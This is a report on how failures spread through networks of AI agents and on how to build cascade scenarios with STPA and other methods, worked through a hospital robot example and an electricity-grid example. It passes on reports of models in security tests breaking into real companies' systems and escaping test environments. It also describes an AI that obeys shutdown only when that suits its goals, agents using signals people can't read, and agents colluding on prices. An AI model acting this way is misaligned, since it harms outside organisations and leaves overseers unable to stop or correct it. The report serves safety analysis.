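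In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties on the public internet, and no authority covers them all. An organisation can withdraw its own agents, limit how fast they act and stop them from dealing with unknown parties. But if a failure spreads through services that many platforms share, Reid and colleagues write, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone". Operators would have to pause several platforms together and undo changes in registries that none of them runs alone. They have no forum for organising this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted its customers' work to stop a cascade. The agents' owners would also be hard to find. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents.

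An organisation can be wrong about its tier. If a company built its service agent for human customers, and a customer sends an agent instead, the company has an unknown agent in its network. It can then no longer switch off everything its agent is dealing with, even though its own software has not changed.

The tiers describe who can stop a failure, not how likely one is. A single company's closely connected agents may fail together faster than unrelated agents that check one another's messages. Much of the analysis of open environments is also forward-looking, because in mid-2026 companies mostly limited their outward-facing agents to narrow tasks.

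### Deviation, Bounded and Strict

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies scenarios by the severity and persistence of the harm they do. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the processes it has already set off.

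Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example through extinction. They put the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

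Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and could estimate the cost of 12. Eight of these are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. The researchers infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to small events. Another explanation is that people seldom write scenarios about small events.

By this standard, a hospital that can't recall its robots for an hour has suffered only a Deviation, although its supervisor has lost control of them. The degrees measure harm, whereas "local" and "network-wide" describe how much of the network people can no longer correct. So a network-wide failure among shopping agents might be a Deviation, while a local failure at a power station might be Bounded.

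Two of the twelve scenarios appear to be alternative endings to one story by Critch and Russell, in which humanity has to decide how to shut down a "production web" of automated companies. In the better ending, people shut it down but face decades of economic disruption as a result. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of this outcome at $16.7 trillion and class it as Bounded. In the worse ending, humanity dies out before it can organise a defence. They estimate the cost of that outcome at $543.5 trillion and class it as Strict.

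Both scales run from 0 to 100. The better ending scores about 90 and the worse one 100, while the threshold for Deviation is 62. Because the scales are logarithmic, the ten-point gap between the endings represents a more than thirtyfold difference in cost. The $16.7 trillion is also the cost of a successful halt, which helps explain why people might delay one.

The cost estimates are very rough. For the better ending, Stix and colleagues applied the 15 percent fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression to today's economy, although the story describes decades of disruption. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. In a third scenario, an AI security system locks people out of the computers that run hospitals, ports and banks. They estimated the cost at $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion by scaling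 up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States.

A more serious problem is that they use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, though they acknowledge that the two need not match. All twelve scenarios therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the chart can't distinguish a severe failure that ends within an hour from a mild one that nobody can end. This distinction matters a great deal for cascades because an automatic halt may stop the first kind but not the second.

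### Security tests that reached real companies

Some of the clearest evidence that a local loss of control can affect outside organisations comes from security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic described a fourth case that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

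The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the released models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

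Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traces all four cases to a misconfiguration by one outside testing partner, which makes them common-cause failures rather than agent-to-agent cascades.

The break-ins still show how a local loss of control can harm outsiders. The people in charge apparently couldn't stop them in time because they didn't know about them. Anthropic found the first three only when it reviewed its records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, missed the fourth case, and a wider search of 481 million found no more. A wrong setting had moved the models from a closed test into an open environment without anyone deciding to move them, whereas Reid and colleagues treat an organisation's tier as the result of its own deployment decisions.

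This can also happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI also disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation of its four cases by the evaluation organisation METR.

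### From local to network-wide

Few local failures are likely to grow into network-wide ones. Many of the mind viruses stopped at the second hop, and action limits ended the outbreak in Microsoft's test. People also notice trouble and step in, as Waymo did. A failure can take over much of a network only if it keeps spreading, gets past every limit, and isn't contained by staff at one organisation after another.

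These limits are design choices, and people can remove them. An action limit that stops a runaway message also stops an agent halfway through a long job, so a company that wants its agents to work overnight has a reason to raise it. Approval steps also slow useful work. Staff notice the inconvenience of a limit every day, but may see its benefit only once in several years.

People can also add limits, and a company that has just had an expensive failure probably will. But organisations that use the same agent software often keep its default settings, so one supplier's choice can weaken the limits in all of them at once. This makes a network-wide failure, which would need weak limits in many organisations at the same time, more likely than if each organisation set its own. In the AgentWorm study, for example, the sandboxing that would have stopped the attack was switched on in almost none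 of the public configurations.

Noticing a failure may also not be enough to stop it. In the AI Village, people saw that the contact list was made up, but telling the agents didn't end the search. Stix and colleagues add that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. In that case, no single event is alarming enough to make anyone act.

None of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 discussed here came close to network-wide loss of control across many organisations. This is only mildly reassuring, because deliberately connected networks of agents were still rare. Anyone writing a scenario that ends in network-wide loss of control should name the limits that would normally stop the failure and explain why each one fails.

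### Planning the response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what people should do once AI systems are outside anyone's control. Its framework covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, a response plan is no use, and people can only prepare beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, though very costly.

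In serious cases, the response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, but none of them is working against people. Gruetzemacher counts cascades among the accidental cases and recommends circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. These are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash.

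In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately resists control and adapts to each countermeasure. Officials should then take increasingly severe steps, authorising each one separately and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to both adversarial and non-adversarial cases into three classes.

| Class | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
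|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic cut-offs and human checkpoints within an organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns and network separation across a country | Shutdown of networks and computing centres |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for threats to humanity's future. Automatic circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for this class, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

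Responders have to know which kind of case they face, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. Operators who can't tell which agent caused a failure will also struggle to tell whether an agent is resisting them. Some cases are mixed. For example, a hostile person may write a self-copying instruction that agents forward without resisting anyone.

Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect systems by default. This makes sense for an infection, but it can worsen an overload. A similar default probably caused the jams in Wuhan. Designers therefore have to choose the default separately for each type of link.

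After containing a failure, people should remove its cause before restoring the systems, or the failure will start again. If the failure was accidental, this may only require switching off the mechanism that triggered the agents and restarting them in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. People also have to remove any false claims or self-copying instructions that agents have stored in their memory files.

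The harm caused by a shutdown is easier to reduce before an emergency than during one. Gruetzemacher argues that more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power would make officials more willing to order a shutdown, because it would do less harm. A hospital could get a similar benefit by having staff practise delivering medicines by hand.

Someone also has to decide when an emergency has begun. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for this in AI companies' published safety frameworks. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommended shared detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and fast, flexible containment measures.

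Since that study appeared in July 2025, California has passed Senate Bill 53. Stix and colleagues note that it requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The usual deadline is 15 days, so a report can help others learn from a failure but comes far too late to help them stop one that doubles every five minutes.

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". In a cascade across several companies, every agent may be acting within its permissions, so a response plan that starts only when one AI system escapes might never be used. A better trigger for networks would be one that operators can measure, such as the share of agents that ignore a stop order. Each organisation would also need to decide in advance whom to call, which agents that person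 may stop, and how essential work will continue without those agents.

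## How to build a cascade scenario

A cascade scenario gives a hospital some idea of how things might go wrong, which it needs to decide in advance whom to call and which agents that person may stop. Building a scenario takes seven steps, though analysts usually go back and correct the early steps as they learn more.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the losses | What patients, staff and owners value | A short list of outcomes to prevent |
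| 2. Map the network | Inventories, logs, visits, interviews | Agents, people, shared systems and the links between them |
| 3. Choose seeds | The map and records of past faults | A few first faults worth following |
| 4. Trace paths | A seed and the map | A chain of steps, each with its cause |
| 5. Mark stopping points | The chain, plus known limits and who has authority | What could stop each step, and why it might not |
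| 6. Describe the end state | The last step of the chain | What no longer works, who can't correct it, for how long |
| 7. Record assumptions | Notes from every other step | A list that other people can check |

Several steps borrow from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for hazards by examining who controls what and what feedback they receive. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for engineers. Governments and supply chains have begun to require it, according to *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026). In March 2025, the engineering association SAE International published an STPA standard that contracts can cite.

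### Losses before causes

For the hospital, the losses might be a patient who goes without urgent medicine, an injury, and an emergency team that arrives late. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes such as "brake failure" at this stage, because naming one early narrows the search for others.

The next item is a list of hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. "A robot obstructs a route that an emergency team needs" is a hazard, even though on most nights nobody needs the route. Reversing this statement gives a safety constraint: robots must not obstruct such a route. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to spot in a longer list.

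Analysts do not consider likelihood at this stage. Leveson and Thomas report that teams on real projects often dismissed hazards early as extremely unlikely, even though the hazards had plausible causes.

### Two maps of one hospital

STPA uses a control structure, a map of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls, and a way of choosing orders based on those beliefs. In the hospital, the supervisor directs the dispatcher, and the dispatcher directs the robots, which report their positions. Suppose there is also a building agent that runs the lifts and doors. It monitors the lift lobby through sensors and can order any robot to clear it.

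Even this small map shows that the dispatcher and the building agent can both give orders to the same robot, but neither receives the other's orders, and the supervisor sees only the dispatcher's screen.

Gaps like this are themselves findings. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) mapped the controls that AI companies describe in public documents. They found four important tasks with nobody named to do them, including pausing or restricting a model. The documents do name an officer who can allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit. The companies may well have someone for each task, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

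A control structure also leaves out physical closeness. The contractor's cleaning machines use the same lift as the delivery robots, but they wouldn't appear on the control structure because the two fleets exchange no orders. Analysts therefore need a second map for robots that shows lifts, corridors, charging points and radio range.

Some links will be missing from both because they are hard to foresee. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped the Washington State ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to pull the cars off.

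People also underestimate how much a diagram omits. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Some people saw a version with major branches missing. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" about sixfold to compensate, but they only roughly doubled it. Experienced mechanics did little better. Adding a box labelled "unknown links" is therefore a weak remedy. It seems better to walk the routes with a porter, compare the map with logs of who contacted whom, and ask the contractor to draw a separate map. The experiment didn't test these checks, but they at least add new information.

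### From a seed to an end state

Good seeds are small and ordinary. A useful set covers different mechanisms, such as a false claim, a hostile instruction and an overload, and different places in the network, such as a hub and a worker. In the hospital example, the seed could again be the false report that the footbridge is closed.

To trace a path, the analyst asks at each step what passes along the link, why the recipient accepts it, and what the recipient then does. For example, a dispatcher accepts a report and sends all four robots through a lift lobby. The robots fill the lobby and block an emergency team.

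The analyst should also identify what could stop the cascade at each step. Another robot that has just crossed the footbridge could contradict the report, but only if the dispatcher asks it. A cap on the number of robots in the lobby would stop the next step, but nobody has set one. If the analyst can't explain why a safeguard is missing or fails, the cascade should end at that step.

The end state should be equally specific, so that the hospital knows what to prepare for. An example is "The lift is out of use for 20 minutes, the supervisor can recall the robots but can't move the contractor's machines, and two wards have no insulin." This description also makes clear that the loss of control is local. A description like "chaos in the hospital" is too vague for planning a response.

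By now the scenario is a story, and stories are persuasive. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the probability of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

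Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another of their studies, about 65 percent of people made this mistake when giving percentages, but about 25 percent did when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. An analyst could therefore ask how many of 100 crowded lobbies would have a blocked lift. Removing details that don't affect what happens, such as the name of the ward, should also help.

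The path also rests on assumptions, for example that the dispatcher acts on a single report. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) points out that STPA has no built-in check for wrong or contradictory assumptions, and proposes formal models that check them for consistency. A simpler precaution is to record who supplied each assumption, when, and what observation would show it to be false.

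### How an order becomes unsafe

Tracing forward finds only the paths that start from the chosen seeds. In STPA, the analyst instead starts with the orders on the map and works out how each could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action is an order, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Dispatcher: "Proceed through the lobby" | Building agent: "Keep the lobby clear" |
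|---|---|---|
| Not given | A robot with urgent medicine gets no order | An emergency team is coming and nobody clears the lobby |
| Given | The emergency team needs the lobby | The only way out leads into the team's path |
| Too early, too late or out of sequence | It arrives just after an order to leave | It arrives once the team is already waiting |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Doesn't apply to a one-off order | It stays in force after the team has gone |

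A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the order, the context and the hazard. An example is "The dispatcher orders a robot to proceed while an emergency team needs the lobby, which obstructs the team's route." The context has to describe the actual situation rather than the controller's beliefs about it. Writing "while the dispatcher wrongly believes the lobby is free" would assume one cause before anyone had looked for others.

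Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. Their claim covers only the types, so an analyst can fill in every cell and still miss a context that matters.

### Four places to look for the cause

Analysts often stop once they have found one plausible cause. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal procedure that makes it harder to stop early, because it requires analysts to search in four places. The table gives a hospital example for each place and another from Carlucci and colleagues' study of an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it.

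| Class of cause | In the hospital | In the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite correct feedback | The dispatcher knows about the emergency but ranks late medicine higher | Each overseer assumes another is dealing with the problem |
| Faulty feedback | The lobby sensor can't see a low robot and reports the lobby empty | A warning is buried among routine records |
| Order not carried out | The order to leave waits behind a queue of route updates | Staff withdraw a permission, but the agent still holds an old credential |
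| Process does not respond as expected | The robot tries to back out, but another is behind it | Staff stop the agent, but programs it started keep running |

For wrong decisions, Thomas also asks for at least one cause that involves a failure and one that doesn't. In less than 15 minutes, experts on one real project supplied several causes that involved no failure.

The Mars Polar Lander shows why causes that involve no failed component matter. As its legs unfolded during the descent, vibration set off the sensors that detect touchdown. The computer shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 50 miles per hour (80 km/h). The software had no rule against cutting the engines without an active landing signal. The safety assessment, which looked for failed components, missed this. Thomas argues that the first row of the table would have exposed the missing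 rule, because it would have made someone ask why the computer might cut the engines when the sensors correctly showed that the lander was in the air. That is plausible, though this question is easier to think of now that the cause is known.

Thomas says that in tests, the procedure made analyses more repeatable and often caught previously unknown flaws. The extra rules take longer to teach. Leveson and Thomas claim more for STPA as a whole: in every comparison, it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many others, at lower cost. Both sets of claims come from people who developed the method. They are also based on the number of causes found, which is easier to measure than the number of accidents prevented.

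### Two controllers and one robot

In the hospital scenario, the emergency team needs the lift, so the building agent orders the nearest robot out of the lobby. The robot backs away. The dispatcher sees urgent medicine leaving its route and orders the robot to proceed. The robot obeys whichever order came last, so it returns, and the building agent repeats its order. Every time the robot crosses the threshold, the lift doors reopen. The lift can't leave, and the other three robots queue behind the first.

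Both orders are reasonable given what each controller can see. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) uses "scenario confusion" for cases where each part acts correctly on a different picture of the situation. Harel gives an example from Kandahar in 2001, where replacing a GPS unit's battery reset the unit and changed the target's coordinates to the unit's own.

An analyst who checks one order at a time could miss the conflict. With two controllers and one order each, there are four combinations:

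| | No order to clear | Order to clear |
|---|---|---|
| **No order to proceed** | The robot stands in the lobby | The robot leaves |
| **Order to proceed** | The robot passes through | The robot goes back and forth |

The top-left cell is a gap in authority, since nobody moves the robot, and the bottom-right cell is an overlap. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kopeikin (2024) extended STPA to search for such combinations and for problems in handing authority from one controller to another. Applying the extension to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft revealed causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied a different extension to missions with several drones, where observers had seen poor communication, unclear roles and misaligned intentions between operators and machines.

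Each order that a controller may or may not give doubles the number of combinations, so ten orders produce 1,024. Kopeikin's procedure keeps the number manageable by comparing broad groups of orders before detailed ones.

The hospital could give the building agent priority for, say, five minutes after each order to clear. That ends the back-and-forth, but a faulty building agent could then hold up the whole fleet. Alternatively, a robot that receives contradictory orders could wait in a marked bay and report the conflict to both controllers and the supervisor. That keeps people informed, but medicine would arrive late. Either change adds a link or an order to the map, so the analyst has to go through the tables again.

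In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) proposes STPA for robots partly because older safety standards assume that designers can fully specify a machine's behaviour in advance. The proposal, which is still in development, adds a supervisor that monitors safety while the robots work.

### What STPA has found about AI agents

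*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system. It follows a single control loop, from the human controller to the AI and back, and lists what could go wrong at each point. In one entry, the AI has different goals from the ones its controller assumes, and it obeys an order to shut down only when obeying doesn't interfere with its own goals.

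Their table can be read in either direction. Someone responsible for a particular system can start with a hazard and look up possible causes, while someone writing rules for AI can start with a property of AI, such as its speed, and look up what it could lead to.

Carlucci and colleagues did a fuller analysis of their coding agent. Their map has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They list eight hazards, including an agent that acts faster than people can detect and intervene, and a system built so that nobody can safely shut it down. Both hazards can also let a cascade escape control.

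An analysis of just seven types of order produced 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 causal scenarios, which were grouped into 35 patterns. In 16 of these patterns, the controller makes the right decision, but the order is not carried out or the process does not respond. The exact split depends on how the scenarios were grouped, but it suggests that a scenario that covers only the causes of bad decisions will leave out a large part of the problem.

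Barrett and colleagues explicitly leave out interactions among several AI agents, and Carlucci and colleagues model only one agent. Their methods are therefore less tested for networks such as the hospital's, which has two automated controllers. Barrett and colleagues add that no method they know of can guarantee finding every hazard.

The size of the analysis is a problem too. Harel argues that STPA is unworkable for large adaptive systems because their possible states multiply too fast for anyone to list. This is partly unfair, because STPA lists orders and contexts rather than every state. But seven orders produced 250 scenarios, which gives an idea of the effort a large network would need.

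Language models can do some of the work of building a scenario. Carlucci and colleagues had one model write candidate scenarios and another group them, but warned that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards in the analysis itself, such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the result. An analyst should also avoid using the model that runs the network, since it may overlook the same hazards as the network does.

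STPA is weaker on gradual change, so Carlucci and colleagues added the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. In one pattern, staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is sensible, but all of them weaken control. These patterns come from public documents, so Carlucci and colleagues couldn't confirm that they occur in practice.

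Analysts using any of these methods will disagree about boundaries, controllers and hazards. If two teams drew the map separately and then compared their versions, they would at least see where they disagree.

### Herman Kahn and Shell

Scenario planning began with much less structure. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might start and develop. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, describes two uses for scenarios. The first is to show how a situation might come about step by step. The second, which is close to marking stopping points, is to show what each person or government could do at each step to prevent the situation, divert it or help it along.

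Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the approach famous in business. Before the 1973 oil crisis, they presented managers with scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices. Wack later wrote that an earlier set had been little help because it only laid out uncertainties the managers already knew. The later scenarios separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and were meant to change how managers saw their business.

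This tradition relies on informed judgement and discussion. It suits questions about how people will behave, which a control structure handles poorly. For example, a nurse may know that the wards will start hoarding insulin after the second late delivery, which makes the shortage worse. However, the results depend heavily on who takes part. Shell's success is also a single case, and companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had less reason to write about them.

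### Twenty-seven combinations

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, helps analysts consider scenarios beyond the ones that first come to mind. They choose several factors, list the possible values of each, and form every combination of those values. They then remove the combinations that contradict themselves.

| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
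|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | False claim | Hostile instruction | Excess work |
| What carries it | Messages | Stored notes | Shared corridors and lifts |
| When staff notice | Within minutes | Within hours | After days |

Three factors with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Suppose the hospital's analysts agree on four inconsistencies.

| Stated inconsistency | Newly removed | Left |
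|---|---|---|
| Corridors and lifts carry neither claims nor instructions | 6 | 21 |
| Stored notes don't carry excess work | 3 | 18 |
| Excess work never goes unnoticed for days, because robots queue | 2 | 16 |
| Robots reread notes only when a shift starts, so nothing spreads through them within minutes | 2 | 14 |

One of the remaining 14 is a false claim that spreads through stored notes and goes unnoticed for days. A group thinking about jammed lifts might never have considered it, but the made-up contact list in the AI Village spread in much the same way.

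The first inconsistency is wrong, because a flaw like the one in Unitree's robots would let a robot carry hostile instructions along a corridor. Correcting this restores three combinations, for a total of 17. Analysts should record each exclusion as an assumption, because a mistaken one removes several scenarios before anyone has looked at them.

The method saves more effort with larger tables. Six factors with four values each give 4,096 combinations, but analysts need only judge 240 pairs of values, and a computer can then check every combination against those judgments. The remaining combinations describe situations but not their causes, so someone still has to trace how each one could come about.

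### Cross-impact analysis and backcasting

In morphological analysis, two values are either compatible or not. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, estimates how much one event changes the probability of another. In an invented example, the hospital is short of porters in 20 percent of weeks and the lobby jams in 10 percent. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 2 percent of weeks. But if the lobby jams in 25 percent of the short-staffed weeks, both happen in 5 percent, so the hospital is two and a half times as likely to have too few people to carry medicines by hand during a jam.

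The method also exposes estimates that can't all be true. These figures imply that the lobby jams in 6.25 percent of fully staffed weeks. If the analysts had also estimated 10 percent for those weeks, jams would occur in 13 percent of all weeks, contradicting their overall estimate of 10 percent. Cross-impact analysis is most useful for finding factors that affect many others. But it requires many judgements, since 20 factors have 380 one-way effects, and a table of pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three things happen together.

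Backcasting starts with an outcome and works backward to the conditions that could produce it. John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for energy planning, where analysts chose a desirable future and worked back to the policies that could lead there. For a cascade, analysts start with an outcome to avoid, such as three hospitals cancelling operations faster than staff can reinstate them. They ask what must have been true just before, and repeat the question until they reach conditions that exist today. This is a good way to find serious failures that none of the chosen seeds led to.

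Knowing the ending makes the path to it look more likely than it is, so the analysts should find at least two separate paths. The hospitals might cancel operations because ambulances arrive at the wrong place, or because the agents that allocate beds all rely on one faulty forecast. A limit on how many operations an agent can cancel without a person's approval would interrupt both paths.

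## A worked scenario: AI agents in an electricity grid

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues published a scenario that traces several such paths through an electricity grid in which AI agents do much of the work. They chose the grid because it combines a fast market with physical equipment. Unlike a crash in share prices, which mainly costs money, trouble in an electricity market could also cut the power to a hospital. But most of their analysis concerns the market, and the step from strange prices to a blackout needs checking.

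### Four levels of agents

| Level | What it contains | Agents in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Appliances, solar panels, perhaps a battery | One agent per device, plus an energy manager that coordinates them and can trade |
| Virtual power plant | Many homes that sell their combined capacity | An aggregator that bids in wholesale markets and shifts demand to quieter hours |
| National grid | Large power stations and the lines that carry their output | Agents that forecast supply and demand, relieve overloaded lines, allocate reserves and look for cyberattacks |
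| Cross-border links | High-voltage lines between countries | Agents that trade power, coordinate frequency and anticipate bottlenecks |

A monitoring system collects measurements such as voltage and frequency and sends them to the control rooms that run the upper levels.

Some households leave their decisions to a virtual power plant, while others run their own trading agent on the open market. Their contracts differ, but they are indirectly linked because all their electricity flows through the same wires.

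To draw these relationships, Darius and colleagues developed a diagram language called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for people, predictable software, and software whose output varies. Lines show whether one agent informs another, exchanges messages with it, or influences it through something they share, such as a price. The last type of line is useful because STPA's map of orders and feedback has no obvious place for influence through something shared.

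A process diagram shows stages as boxes. Solid arrows give their order, and dashed arrows mark feedback, where a later stage strengthens or weakens an earlier one. Individual actions appear at the bottom, with the patterns they produce together above them. As Darius and colleagues acknowledge, the diagrams have a grammar but no precise meaning yet, so nobody can use one to calculate whether a feedback loop will grow or die out.

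### The herding loop

Herding means that agents copy one another instead of judging the facts separately. In the scenario it has four stages:

1. A forecast or news report contains a favourable signal, and several trading agents detect it.
2. These agents automatically buy electricity, which raises the price slightly.
3. Other agents and human traders that follow trends notice the rise and buy too, so the price rises further.
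4. Trade news sites report the rise. Trading agents read the reports as another favourable signal, and the loop starts again.

It ends when traders take their profits or a shock, such as the failure of a power station, sends the price down.

For the first stage, Darius and colleagues give the example of an optimistic forecast of renewable energy. This is an odd choice, because plenty of wind and sun should make electricity cheaper, so a sensible agent would sell. The scenario still works, because the same loop can push prices down.

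The first two stages are a common-cause event because several agents react to one signal. The cascade begins at the third stage, when some agents' purchases lead other agents to buy. It grows only if each round of buying provokes a larger one, and the study doesn't estimate whether it would. Darius and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues that found herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and crises such as COVID-19. This is decent evidence that traders in general herd, but not that AI agents would herd more than people do.

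### Collusion and mixed strategies

Tacit collusion is price-fixing without an agreement. One company's pricing agent raises its price a little. A competitor's agent detects the increase and learns that matching it earns more than undercutting it. Since the higher price has held, the first agent tries another increase. This can happen without anyone at either company knowing. If both companies buy their software from one supplier, that supplier can also become a hub that coordinates their prices.

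The study's real-world example is RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software accused of helping landlords align their rents by using competitors' private data. In electricity, Paudel and Das modelled competing charging stations for electric cars and found moderate collusion, between 0.14 and 0.45 on their index.

Darius and colleagues argue that collusion and herding can reinforce each other, because sellers' agents can push prices higher while a herd is buying. Their claim that collusion also endangers the grid itself is less convincing, because a price that stays too high costs customers money but doesn't cause their batteries to switch at the same moment.

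Prices become harder to predict when agents follow different strategies. The scenario adds contrarian agents, which sell when prices look too high and buy when they look too low. It also adds manipulative agents, which make small purchases to fake a trend and sell once other agents have followed it. As a result, bubbles of various sizes keep forming and collapsing.

Contrarian agents usually calm a market, but they can overreact. Suppose the price is 10 euros above normal, and trend-followers alone would push it to 11 euros above normal in the next round. If contrarians take 3 euros off that, the price ends the round 8 euros above normal, and it soon settles if later rounds follow the same proportions. If they take off 23 euros, the price ends the round 12 euros below normal, then rises to 14.40 euros above normal in the next, and the swings keep growing. This can happen even if every agent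 is working as designed. These invented figures produce regular swings. The study describes chaotic swings, which would require a more complicated rule, but it includes no simulation showing that they would occur.

### Languages that agents develop

Agents that must cooperate while each sees only part of the situation can develop their own signals during training. In a smart-grid model by Zhang and colleagues, agents learned to communicate only when it helped. They sent up to 30 to 40 percent fewer messages, and voltage remained at least as stable.

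The scenario describes a seven-stage cascade that builds on this ability. Agents interact without a central plan and develop their own signals, which people can't read. Their coordination works in familiar conditions but can easily fail in unusual ones. An attacker learns the signals and sends false ones. Security software misses the false signals because the agents' normal traffic keeps changing. The agents stop cooperating, and the failure spreads to the power lines.

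Darius and colleagues assembled these stages from separate studies, none of which observed the whole sequence. The second stage is an obvious place to stop the cascade. It would be much less likely if grid companies required agents to use a fixed set of messages, as designers of cooperating agents often have.

### What 600,000 home batteries could do

None of the four patterns comes with an estimate of how much electricity the agents could move. A rough calculation helps. Suppose the price drops and 600,000 home batteries start charging at once, each at 5 kW. Demand jumps by

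600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000 MW,

roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the batteries were supplying 5 kW each just before, every one of them changes the balance by 10 kW, and 300,000 are enough.

Grid operators in continental Europe keep reserves for a shock of this size. A document from ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator, gives the traditional rule: the fastest reserve must cover the worst expected combination of outages, which is 3,000 MW in either direction. Since 18 December 2025, ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* has relied on a probability calculation instead. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators.)

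It still seems safe to treat 3,000 MW as a minimum after the change. The EU energy agency ACER said the new method is meant to raise the figure, according to the minutes of a European committee on grid operation (SO ESC, 2025). The operators' shares for 2025, listed in ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), already add up to about 3,150 MW.

The batteries would therefore use up nearly all of the fastest reserve, which is kept for such events. This reserve typically acts within 30 seconds and stops the grid's frequency from drifting further from its normal 50 hertz. Operators aim for the frequency to settle within 0.2 hertz of normal. Slower reserves then replace the fastest one and return the frequency to 50 hertz, with a target of 15 minutes. On an ordinary day, 600,000 batteries would cause an alarming dip in frequency but no blackout.

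### What else would have to fail

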